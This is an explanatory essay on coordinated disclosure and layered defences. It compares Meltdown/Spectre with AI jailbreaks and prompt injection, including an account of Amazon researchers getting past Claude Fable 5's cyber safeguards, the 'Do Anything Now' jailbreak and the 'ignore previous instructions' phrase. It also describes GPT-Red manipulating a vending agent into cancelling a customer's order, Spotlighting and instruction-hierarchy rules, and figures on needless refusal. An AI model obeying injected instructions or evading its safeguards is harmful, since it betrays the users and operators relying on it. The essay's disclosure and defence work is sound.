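Telling more people makes an early leak more likely. Doerr made this point from experience, and was amazed that thousands of people across the industry had kept the secret for six months. Manion accepted the point, but said he knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had notified, in tens of thousands of cases, and of none by the US government's own response teams. That record is encouraging but not conclusive, because most of those cases were much less valuable to an attacker or a journalist than a flaw in nearly every fast processor. A stronger argument for telling more people is that the secret leaked from the smaller group anyway. Manion thought a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case of this size. If he was right, the companies should have planned for it to end early and told defenders before it did.

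Even a sensible rule for notifying governments could have been too late. Microsoft runs a programme that gives qualifying governments five days' notice of vulnerabilities. With publication planned for January 9, that notice would have gone out on January 4, one day after the news broke.

Manion considers the general problem unsolved, mainly because it involves organising people. A coordinator will almost inevitably miss some affected company or keep others waiting for the slowest. Companies also worry about which governments to tell, since a government can be both a customer and a regulator, and may want to use a weakness itself. He doubts that one global coordinator could handle nearly every case, and suggests a more formal network of the national centres that already cooperate, such as those in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands. But companies may hesitate to share secrets with centres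 tied to governments.

### How an AI model changes the embargo

The three tiers fit AI fairly well. A model's developer is the original maker, companies that build applications on the model come second, and critical services that depend on those applications come third. Flaws can spread horizontally, as when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, or vertically, as when a prompt injection works on every product built on one model. The embargo is harder to apply to AI.

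An embargo normally ends when a fix is ready, but there may never be a fix for jailbreaks and prompt injection as a class. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, dispute this because some methods let a developer block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both positions can hold if blocking one family leaves others open. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also protect every user at once by adding a filter, which no chip maker could do. An embargo can therefore reasonably last until there is a defence against the reported technique, whereas one that waited for a fix to the whole class might never end.

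Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that an attack on one AI system will likely succeed on another, so a careful researcher might want to warn a dozen organisations. Filling in all their forms could take a day or more. If the researcher gives up after the first, the other developers remain exposed to a flaw that a competitor already knows about.

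Open-weight models are even harder to protect because anyone can download the weights, the numbers that training produced, and run a copy. The developer can release a safer version but cannot make people install it, and a safeguard classifier on the developer's own servers does not protect copies running elsewhere. Keeping a weakness secret still gives large hosting companies time to add their own filters, but there is no date by which every copy will be safe.

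The last difference is that publishing a jailbreak can give attackers more than the Spectre paper did. Readers of that paper still had to write an attack program and make it work on a particular chip. A jailbreak can be text that anyone can paste into a chatbot, so publishing a working prompt means publishing the attack itself. How much this matters depends on how many kinds of request the prompt works on. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, distinguishes jailbreaks that work for only one or a few requests from universal ones, such as the "Do Anything Now" prompt from ChatGPT's early days, which worked when added to almost any forbidden question.

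### When a jailbreak report reached the White House

In June 2026, a report of a way past one AI model's safeguards went from the researchers who found it to the US government within days. Anthropic had released the model, Claude Fable 5, on June 9 with safeguards meant to block its use in cyberattacks. A version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, was available only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

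Amazon promptly told Anthropic, as coordinated disclosure requires. But *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate disclosure, with Amazon calling officials that night to share its report. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times in advance and that officials had not objected.

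The next day the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. It set a 90-minute deadline and then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

Anthropic argued from the start that other available models could do the same thing, and its later tests supported this. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had billions of dollars at stake in that conclusion, but others with access to the report and those models could check it. The company also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique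 more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

Unlike in 2018, government officials in 2026 heard about the attack early enough to act, but before anyone had established how much it added to what attackers could already do. Early notice to a government is more useful when it comes with an assessment of severity, and in June 2026 the AI industry had no agreed way to write one.

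### Grading a jailbreak

Software security has had such a method for years, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produced the severity ratings for EchoLeak. Soon after restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft equivalent for cyber jailbreaks, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from CJS-0 (informational only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

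An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results to get a provisional level:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. If the answer is no distance at all, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
- Breadth is the number of different attack tasks the technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
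- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

A jailbreak's capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it before anyone knew of it would have scored high. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's comparison with other models makes the Amazon finding look minor.

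Under the scoring rules, a technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so a jailbreak's severity rating can depend on whether an embargo holds. This gives researchers credit for discretion, but it may make a finding look safer than it is. More than one research team found Meltdown and Spectre, and one team's silence would not have stopped another from finding them. A jailbreak that a patient outsider could rediscover should probably keep some of its discoverability score even if the first reporter keeps it confidential.

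Under the other rule, an assessor may raise the level but never lower it. One reason to raise it is that the jailbreak exploits a basic capability that will take a long time to patch, so a design weakness counts as more serious because it is hard to fix. Google, in its reporting policy, treats the same difficulty as a reason to exclude jailbreaks from its disclosure programme.

The draft covers only cyberattacks, and a developer using it still grades its own product. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, followed in November with a proposal for a broader rating system modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the ratings depend on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

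### Where a researcher can report an AI weakness

A researcher's options for reporting a jailbreak depend heavily on the kind of harm and the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed these options in August 2026. Much of what they found concerns bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and NDA for non-disclosure agreement.

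| Developer | Route for jailbreaks | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for CBRN jailbreaks | Admission to the programme and an NDA covering prompts, outputs and findings |
| Anthropic, CBRN | Bounty | Admission and an NDA that covers even resolved jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, cyber | Open channel for Fable 5 | No NDA and no payment; publication after agreeing the timing; reports to other developers allowed |
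| Google | Feedback buttons in its products | No acknowledgement and no way to follow a report |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | Outside the bounty programme |
| Meta | None in its vulnerability programme | Jailbreaks excluded |

The programmes that exclude jailbreaks concentrate on traditional security problems, such as stolen company data or access to another user's account. A prompt injection that leaks data resembles a conventional vulnerability, and Microsoft handled EchoLeak as one. Prompt injections are much less likely to qualify for these programmes if they only make a model say something foolish.

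Some reporting channels do not work in practice. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak with evidence that the model would give guidance on chemical weapons. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since a record of known risks could help a plaintiff prove negligence.

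Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most strongly to the NDAs. Companies have a good reason to want secrecy while a jailbreak still works, but these agreements, unlike an embargo, never end. The agreements also leave unclear whether a researcher may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let the agreements keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and to tell governments and other affected developers. Anthropic's cyber channel already comes close to this. They attribute its openness to pressure on the company after the Fable 5 shutdown, and note that its programme for CBRN jailbreaks, which could do at least as much harm, remains closed.

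### Getting one report to every affected developer

Developers can also pass findings to one another. The Frontier Model Forum has an agreement that lets its members share information about jailbreaks and defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it. Until members publish this, outsiders cannot tell whether a report to one member reaches the others. The agreement does not help developers outside the forum.

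In March 2025, 34 researchers from machine learning, law, security and other fields proposed a more open arrangement. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, say it calls for better protection for independent researchers, a standard way to report flaws, and shared infrastructure to coordinate the response. Developers would promise not to take action against researchers who act in good faith, which means avoiding harm to real users, protecting privacy and giving developers a chance to respond before publication. Myers reported for Stanford University that the group also began talks about piloting a Disclosure Coordination Center.

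Part of that plan now exists as software. FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, lets a researcher use one form to prepare a report for every affected developer, coordinator and incident database. The form asks for between six and about 30 pieces of information. The accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), audited 12 reporting systems and found that groups that receive reports rarely share them with others who need them. At its release, Zhu and colleagues called the system a demonstration, and it delivered reports only to the few organisations that had agreed to accept them.

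FLARE-AI's connections include CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The university says CERT/CC's experts will review reports from FLARE-AI, arrange disclosure with the affected companies where warranted, and issue CVE numbers. CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is the public catalogue that lists EchoLeak, and people use its numbers to make sure they are discussing the same weakness.

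Flaws in AI systems can therefore get CVE numbers, but some are easier to number than others. EchoLeak was easy because it affected one product and Microsoft could say when it had fixed the flaw. The three original variants of Meltdown and Spectre each received a number, and later variants could get their own. Jailbreaks are harder to number because changing a few words may produce either a new attack or another copy of the old one, and because a hosted model can change without any version number that a customer could check. CVE numbers are most useful for identifying a technique and the products tested against it, and much less useful for identifying a single prompt.

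Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearinghouse to do for AI what CERT/CC does for software. It would accept reports all year, grade them on one scale, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo with a fixed time limit. Manion's doubts about a single global coordinator apply here only in part. Few developers make the most capable models, so one body could plausibly reach them all, but it could not contact everyone who has built an application on those models or downloaded an open-weight copy. A store of working jailbreaks would also attract thieves.

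### What to do with a new finding

Experience with processors and Fable 5 suggests the following order for anyone who finds a weakness in an AI model, whether or not they work for the company that made it.

1. Read the terms before submitting. An NDA without an end date may prevent a researcher from warning other developers, and it is easier to decline one than to get out of it.
2. Report first to those who can change the weak part. For a jailbreak that is the model's developer. For an injection it is also the maker of the application, who can often block the route by which data escapes long before anyone improves the model. State near the top of the message who else knows and who is expected to tell the rest, since the chip makers missed exactly that information in 2017.
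3. Find out whether other models have the same weakness, and tell their developers at the same time. If testing them is impractical or not allowed, assume that some of them do.
4. Compare the result with what public tools and other models can already do. A large gain in capability justifies waking people up at night, and no gain means that the report can wait its turn.
5. Agree on a publication date at the start, along with what everyone will do if the news leaks. Google's 90 days is a sensible upper limit for one technique against a hosted model, given that Anthropic had a new classifier in place 18 days after the government's order.
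6. Warn major customers, critical services and governments before publication, with the severity assessment and the planned response attached. If someone is already using the attack to do serious damage, tell them at once and send the assessment later.

The public report should cover which systems are affected, what the attack can reach, how often it works and what users can do about it. The finder should keep the working prompt and any dangerous output private at least until the affected developers have blocked the technique. If open-weight copies remain exposed, these details may never be safe to publish. But other researchers need them to check the claim, so the finder can share them privately with a few who have agreed to keep them secret.

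Publishing without a fix is sometimes right. Manion warns that announcing a problem without offering any defence mostly helps attackers, so the decision depends mainly on whether readers can protect themselves. With prompt injection they often can, for example by removing an assistant's access to email or requiring approval before it sends anything, so a warning is useful even if the model never improves. With a jailbreak that produces weapons advice, members of the public can do almost nothing. Once the agreed date has passed or the developer has stopped answering, the finder should normally publish only that the weakness exists and how serious it is. If the technique is already circulating, secrecy protects nobody, and the finder should tell defenders everything they need that same day.

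## How chip and software makers layered partial fixes

The companies that knew about Meltdown and Spectre in 2017 could change operating systems, browsers and compilers (which turn source code into machine instructions). Chip makers could also update microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor that control some of its behaviour. No single change covered the whole problem, so the companies used several at once.

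Each measure protects a particular boundary, such as the one between a program and the kernel, between two virtual machines on one server, or between two websites open in the same browser. A measure that works at one boundary may do nothing at another.

### Separate page tables for the kernel

Programs use their own memory addresses, which the processor looks up in a page table to find the physical location. Before 2018, a program's page table usually listed the kernel's memory too, and Meltdown attacks used those entries to read that memory.

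Kernel page-table isolation gives each program two page tables. While the program runs, the processor uses a short table that leaves out nearly all of the kernel. When the program calls the kernel, for example to open a file, the processor switches to the full table, then switches back. A Meltdown attacker can still try to read a kernel address, but the short table has no location for it, so the processor has nothing to fetch. The constant switching slows the machine.

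*Evolution of Defenses against Transient-Execution Attacks* (Canella, Pudukotai Dinakarrao and colleagues, 2020) traces the method to KAISER, an academic design that Linux developers adopted. Microsoft built its own version for Windows, called KVA Shadow (Microsoft, 2018).

On Intel and AMD processors, the short table still has to include some privileged kernel memory, and Canella and colleagues point out that an attacker can still read that part. Randal adds that the separation has no effect on the other variants of Meltdown. But it works well against the original attack, because it removes the data from the table instead of trying to stop the processor from reading it.

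### Protecting the branch predictor

Spectre variant 2 exploits indirect branches, jumps whose destination a program works out as it runs. The processor guesses the destination from a record of earlier jumps, and an attacker's program can put misleading entries in that record.

Retpoline, a technique from Google, has the compiler replace each indirect jump with a sequence ending in a return, the instruction that normally takes a program back to the point where it called a function. Processors usually predict returns from a separate record. Retpoline sets up that record so that the processor's wrong guess leads into a harmless loop rather than to a destination chosen by an attacker. The processor stays in the loop until the real destination is available.

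Retpoline needs no new hardware, but developers have to recompile the software they want to protect. On Intel's Skylake generation, it covers most cases but not all, according to Linux kernel documentation's *Spectre Side Channels*. When the record for returns runs out, these chips can fall back on the record that attackers can manipulate. To address this weakness, operating systems fill the record for returns with harmless entries at certain moments.

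Intel and AMD also added controls to the processor itself:

- Indirect Branch Restricted Speculation (IBRS) stops less privileged code, such as an ordinary program, from influencing predictions in more privileged code, such as the kernel.
- The Indirect Branch Predictor Barrier (IBPB) stops code that ran before it from influencing predictions for code that runs after it. An operating system can use it when switching from one program to another.
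- Single Thread Indirect Branch Predictors (STIBP) stop two programs running on the same core at the same time from influencing each other's predictions.

The second and third controls can slow programs down, so Linux lets an administrator apply them to every program or only to selected ones. Randal notes that Intel and AMD both recommend leaving STIBP off by default. A computer can therefore support a protection that most of its programs don't use.

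Having more than one layer proved useful in 2022. Linux developers had preferred retpoline to IBRS because it was faster (VMware, 2022). When researchers showed that retpoline was not completely secure, the developers made IBRS, which was already available, the default on the affected processors.

Enhanced IBRS, a later version of IBRS, separates the kernel's record of destinations from that of ordinary programs, but the kernel and those programs still share a history of recent branches that also affects the processor's guess. Closing that path takes another control. Randal's more basic objection is that all these controls separate the attacker from the victim, so they can't help when hostile code and the secret are in the same program.

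### Hardening code one check at a time

Spectre variant 1 exploits safety checks. Suppose a program has a list of ten items and checks that a requested position is within the list before reading the item there. If the check has always passed before, the processor may predict that it will pass again and briefly read memory far beyond the end of the list.

Index masking adds arithmetic that gives a safe answer even when the guess is wrong. In the version that Mcilroy and colleagues describe, for a list of *n* items and a requested position *i*, the program reads position

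*i* × *c*, where *c* is 1 if *i* is less than *n*, and 0 otherwise.

A request for position 5,000 in the ten-item list then becomes a request for position 0. The processor calculates *c* instead of guessing it, so the attacker learns nothing about the memory beyond the list. Linux includes a ready-made function for this, which the kernel documentation recommends for preventing such leaks. In some other places, kernel developers insert a barrier that makes the processor wait for the check to finish.

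The arithmetic is simple, but knowing where to put it is hard. Linux developers audit the code and run scanning tools to find risky places, then protect each one. *Spectre Side Channels* states that there is "no guarantee" this covers every possible attack. The Linux file that reports a computer's exposure to variant 1 has entries for "Not affected", "Vulnerable" and "Mitigation", but none for "fixed".

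Programmers can also remove masking by accident. The extra arithmetic doesn't change the result of a correct run, so it looks unnecessary. Mcilroy and colleagues report that an engineer working on V8, the engine that runs web page code in Chrome, added an optimisation without realising that it deleted Spectre protections inserted at an earlier stage. Ordinary tests of V8's output would not have revealed the loss, because programs still gave the right answers.

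### Browsers move the secrets out of reach

In early 2018, Chrome could still put several websites in one process. Browser makers first tried to make the leak harder to measure. They reduced the precision of the clocks available to web pages to 20 microseconds or even 1 millisecond, far too coarse to time a single memory read directly. They also switched off SharedArrayBuffer, a feature that lets parts of a web application share memory, because an attacker can turn it into a precise clock. This disrupted legitimate applications, including AutoCAD (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, *Site Isolation*, 2019).

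Coarser clocks slowed attackers but didn't stop them. Attackers can build a clock from other browser features in many ways, and they can amplify a small delay until a coarse clock registers it. Mcilroy and colleagues still leaked more than 10 bytes per second from web page code using a low-resolution timer.

Chrome's developers also added masking and similar protections to V8 and shipped some of them in versions 64 to 67. But they would have had to protect millions of lines of other browser code as well.

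In May 2018 the team gave up the assumption behind both approaches. Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* (2018) tells developers to assume that "any active code can read any data in the same address space", meaning the memory of one process. If that is true, no check inside the process can keep a secret there. The team therefore planned to keep sensitive data from other websites out of any process that runs untrusted code.

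Chrome does this through site isolation, which gives each website its own process. Google had started the project before Spectre, to limit the damage from ordinary bugs in the code that displays pages. It took almost 450,000 lines of code. One page can contain frames from several sites, such as an advertisement next to a news article, so Chrome had to divide the page among processes and still make it look and behave like one page.

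Separate processes would achieve little if a hostile page could request another site's data. For example, a page might request a private document as if it were an image. Chrome therefore filters data in formats that commonly hold sensitive information before it reaches the page's process. It also has to withhold saved passwords and card numbers until the user indicates that a site should have them.

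Chrome 67 turned on site isolation by default on desktop computers, and Google (2018) announced at the same time that it planned to restore precise timers there. Android phones have less memory to spare for extra processes. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, they got site isolation in version 77, for sites that users log into. Mozilla also concluded that Firefox needed the operating system's process separation, which Mozilla's Anny Gakhokidze called the only way to provide the necessary protection (The Hacker News, 2021).

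### Why the change of assumption lasted

Once site isolation was on, Chrome restored SharedArrayBuffer and the precise timers and removed the protections from its JavaScript compiler. The narrower patches had given developers time to deploy site isolation, and the developers no longer thought the patches' benefits justified their drawbacks for users.

Those patches depended on assumptions about how an attack would work. Coarser clocks help only if the attack needs precise timing, and masking an index helps only if the attack goes through that index. Researchers kept finding attacks that broke these assumptions. Site isolation instead keeps different sites' data in separate processes, so an attacker who finds a new way to read a process's memory still won't find another site's password there. Reis and colleagues compared it with the other browser defences and found that it stopped every applicable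 attack on data within the process, including types that compilers struggled to prevent.

Site isolation also limits the harm from ordinary bugs. Reis and colleagues found 94 reports from 2014 to 2018 of bugs that let one site access another's documents, and site isolation mitigates such bugs within the limits of its coverage. In the six months before the launch, Chrome received nine reports of ways to bypass the rule that separates sites. It received two in the six months after, and site isolation mitigated both. These numbers are small, but a defence is easier to justify keeping when it helps against several kinds of attack.

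Chrome's protection still has gaps. It assigns processes by site, so two addresses under the same registered domain can share one. Reis and colleagues chose this because up to 13.4% of page loads used a feature that stricter separation might have broken. Images, video and scripts from other sites can also still enter a site's process.

Site isolation's biggest limitation is that it relies on the operating system and the processor to keep processes apart. Chromium's developers write that an application can do nothing if they fail. Chrome could drop its own narrow patches only because other companies kept the lower-level protections in place.

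### Restricting shared cores

Many processors let one core run two streams of instructions, called threads, at the same time. Intel calls this hyper-threading. The threads share caches and predictors, so an attacker on one may be able to spy on a program running on the other. This particularly concerns cloud companies, because different customers might share a core unless the company prevents it.

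STIBP blocks one path between the threads. Cloud software can go further by scheduling the threads of one customer's virtual machine together, so that different customers never use the same core at once. When a core switches from one virtual machine to another, the software clears the core's innermost cache. Canella and colleagues describe this scheduling and cache clearing as defences against later members of the Meltdown family.

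The strictest option is to turn hyper-threading off, which reduces the computer's capacity. Randal cites one attack for which this was the only successful mitigation. But even separate cores share some parts of the processor, and another attack she describes leaked data through a buffer that all the cores shared.

### The faulty patches of January 2018

Some early patches caused new problems. Fortune (2018) reported on January 9 that Microsoft had paused Windows updates for some computers with AMD processors because the updates could stop those computers from starting. Microsoft said that some AMD chipsets did not match the technical documentation it had received. Microsoft's *Windows operating system security update for AMD-based devices* records that the company later resolved the problem with AMD and resumed the updates.

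Intel's new microcode made some computers reboot unexpectedly. In a January 22 statement, reposted in Firmware Security's *Intel* (2018), the company told computer makers, cloud providers and users to stop installing the microcode. Technology Decisions' *Intel confirms reboot issue with Spectre fix* lists six processor generations on which Intel had reproduced the reboots.

The most serious error was in Microsoft's Meltdown update for 64-bit Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2. *Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2 x64 fail to protect kernel* (Dormann, 2018) reports that the update set a memory permission incorrectly, which might let any program read and write all of the kernel's memory. Meltdown had only allowed reading. Microsoft released the update in January, and the flaw became public on March 27. Code that used the flaw to take full control of a computer was soon publicly available.

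A staged rollout, in which a company updates a small share of machines and watches them before continuing, would probably have caught the reboots, because they appeared on common processors and Intel could reproduce them. It would also have limited the startup failures to a few computers, if the first group had included the older AMD machines. Testing against AMD's documentation could not have replaced a staged rollout, because the documentation was wrong for those machines. Intel did release the corrected microcode in stages, sending an early version to industry partners for testing before the final release.

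A staged rollout would probably have missed the Windows 7 error, since a computer with the wrong permission could run normally. To find it, someone had to check whether an ordinary program could reach the kernel's memory, which the patch was supposed to prevent.

Rolling out fixes in stages leaves some machines unprotected for longer, so the order matters. Manion told the Senate that the greatest risk was to systems where several users run code, such as shared cloud servers, and that individual users might gain little from the updates. He advised operators of industrial control and other safety-critical systems not to install updates without significant testing. Cloud companies therefore had good reason to install the updates first, while a factory could wait for their results.

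### Randal's case against the pile of layers

In 2023 Randal argued that the popular defences protected against only a small subset of Spectre's variants. Vendors kept adding layers of defence, each with its own drawbacks, as new variants appeared, while better designs went unused. Oracle's guide to variant 2 opens with 21 names of attacks, processor parts and defences that a reader may have come across, which gives an idea of the burden on administrators.

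Canella and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2020. They divided an attack into six steps and sorted the defences by the step they block. Academic researchers had proposed ways to stop discarded work from leaving a trace of the secret in the processor, but the industry had no defence aimed at that step.

Randal is most hopeful about selective speculation, a general approach she considers the most successful so far for both security and speed. In one form, the processor still guesses, but after loading a value based on a guess, it delays any instruction that could leak the value until it has confirmed the guess. Other instructions run ahead as usual.

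Vendors have practical reasons for keeping the old layers. VMware points out that systems from 2018 and before need software patches, and a better chip design doesn't protect computers people already own. Existing programs also have to keep working, which Randal accepts is one of the main difficulties with selective speculation. A processor that restricts speculation may also run more slowly, even for customers who never run untrusted code.

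The better designs that went unused were also not fully finished. Randal reports that the makers of one, SpecTerminator, measured a 6% slowdown, but an independent evaluation found 25% and showed that one of its protections did not work as intended. A company that had built such a design into its chips too early might have been unable to correct it. Her criticism is therefore strongest for processors designed well after 2018, whose makers had time to test alternatives. Layered partial fixes were the only practical choice for machines already in use.

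| Layer | Boundary protected | Known gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel page-table isolation | Program and kernel | Some kernel memory stays in the short table; no effect on other Meltdown variants |
| Retpoline | Mainly program and kernel, virtual machine and host | Relies on the predictor for returns, which attackers can also mislead |
| IBRS | Less privileged and more privileged code | No protection when attacker and victim have the same privilege; the enhanced version still shares branch history |
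| IBPB | Programs or virtual machines that take turns on a core | Often applied only to selected programs; no help within one program |
| STIBP | Threads sharing a core | Often off by default; covers only branch prediction |
| Index masking and barriers | The limits that a safety check enforces | Developers can miss places or remove the protection by accident |
| Coarser browser clocks | Web page and any data it could read by timing | Attackers can build other clocks or amplify the delay |
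| Site isolation | One website and another | Addresses within a site can share a process; images and scripts still enter; depends on the layers below |
| Restricting or disabling shared cores | Customers on one server | Separate cores still share some parts of the processor |

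## Layering partial mitigations around an AI model

AI developers also rely on layers of partial defences. Microsoft (2025) divides them into probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Training a model to ignore instructions in email is probabilistic, while software that blocks email to anyone outside the company is deterministic, because it does so whatever the model outputs. Chrome's site isolation is also deterministic, since it keeps another site's password away from hostile code instead of trying to recognise the code.

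Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they exist, but nobody has found a deterministic way to detect an injection. Developers therefore use probabilistic layers to stop most attacks from changing what the model does, and firm limits to contain the rest.

### Training the model to rank instructions

Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models learn to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the current order as system, developer, user, tool. System messages now contain OpenAI's own rules, and the company that built the application puts its instructions in a separate developer message. If a developer instructs the model to tutor maths without giving away answers, and a student asks for just the answer, the model should offer a hint instead.

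Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule exactly. Start with *B*₀, the set of all possible responses, and go down the ranking. If *C*ᵢ is the set of responses that source *i* allows, then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if doing so doesn't break a higher-ranked one. This leaves a gap for prompt injection. A user who asks for a summary of her email hasn't forbidden the assistant to forward a file, so a planted request to forward one doesn't conflict with her instructions. OpenAI also wants its models to ignore malicious instructions in tool output, but to do that they have to judge which instructions are malicious.

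To train the ranking, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks that a short program could check, such as never using a certain word. A separate attacker model then tried to make the model being trained break the rule, revising its message after each failure. Some tasks only looked forbidden, and refusing those counted as a failure. Without them, the model's average score on tests for needless refusal fell from 0.95 to 0.83, where 1 is best.

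The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 tests of instruction ranking from 84.1% to 94.1%. Paid testers, who refined their attacks as they went, succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and still succeeded on 11.7% against the trained one.

### GPT-Red: an attacker that supplies the training attacks

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much larger effort of this kind, in which OpenAI trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, alongside varied defender models. Each training scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page or the body of an email, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack succeeds. The defenders earn a reward when they resist the attack and also finish the user's task, so a defender that refuses everything earns nothing. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red's old attacks stop earning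 rewards and it has to find new ones.

OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. The method resembles Canella and colleagues' search for undiscovered processor attacks, except that a model does the searching and OpenAI trains the defending model on every attack found. It also uses far more resources, since training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest late-stage training runs.

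GPT-Red is a strong attacker. In a replica of an earlier contest, it broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it). After practising on a simulation, it also got a live AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item and cancel another customer's order. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, fails on only 0.05% of the attempts OpenAI classes as direct prompt injections.

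That last figure measures resistance to the attacker whose output helped to train the model. An attacker that uses different methods might succeed more often. Even a familiar attack can still work some of the time. One type that an early version of GPT-Red discovered had success rates as high as 95% or more against GPT-5.1, and OpenAI gives its rate against GPT-5.6 Sol only as "below 10%". The company keeps GPT-Red internal so that criminals cannot use it, but this also prevents outsiders from running it against other companies' models.

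The automated attackers used to test a model also need regular replacement. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described automated attacks on the company's browser agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company tested GPT-6 Astra in September with newer attackers and found the model significantly more robust to injections than GPT-5.6 Sol.

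### Marking outside text as data

Developers can also label text that comes from outside the application. Microsoft's method, Spotlighting, has three versions. Delimiting puts a random marker before and after the outside text, so an outsider can't easily fake where it ends. Datamarking inserts a special symbol between the words, which keeps the label visible throughout a long document. Encoding rewrites the whole text in a form such as base64, which a capable model can decode but looks nothing like the developer's instructions. In each version, developers use the system prompt to tell the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

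The versions differ in how easy they are to build, how many injections they stop and how much they interfere with the task. David C notes that even simple XML tags around outside text can help. But these marks don't enforce a separation, and neither do the special tokens that show where each message begins.

Extra prompting like this may add little to a model that already ranks instructions well. Guo and colleagues tested a related method, which repeats the trusted instruction after the untrusted text, along with several other additions to the prompt. Most of these additions made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust. With the trained version, small gains in robustness came with larger losses in capability, and some additions made the model less robust. A developer should therefore test marking on the model it will ship with, and test it again after changing models.

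### Filters, and why lists of bad phrases fail

Microsoft also runs a classifier called Prompt Shields over incoming text to detect injections before they affect the answer. The simplest such filter would block a list of known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". David C warns against relying on these lists because there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack. The list would also block harmless messages, such as a security newsletter that quotes the phrase.

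A trained classifier does better than a list of known wordings because it can recognise wordings it has never encountered, but an attacker can still keep rewriting a message until it passes. Microsoft keeps updating Prompt Shields to cover new attack techniques.

Anthropic uses classifiers mainly against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two, one that checks the user's input and one that checks the model's output as the model generates it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", written rules about what is harmful and what is allowed. The rules permit help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. When the rules change, Anthropic can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

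Anthropic reports that these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Participants in a public bug bounty found one universal jailbreak. Later testing exposed a structural weakness. Because the two classifiers worked separately, an attacker could get past them by making the request and the answer each look harmless on its own.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request. They then put a cheap screening step in front of it. This is a probe, a small formula that takes numbers the guarded model has already computed, multiplies them by learned weights and turns the total into a probability of harm. Averaging over neighbouring tokens keeps one odd word from setting it off. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange,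 and the system combines the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers attack each design with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a vulnerability as high-risk if it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's for more than five of the questions.

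| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
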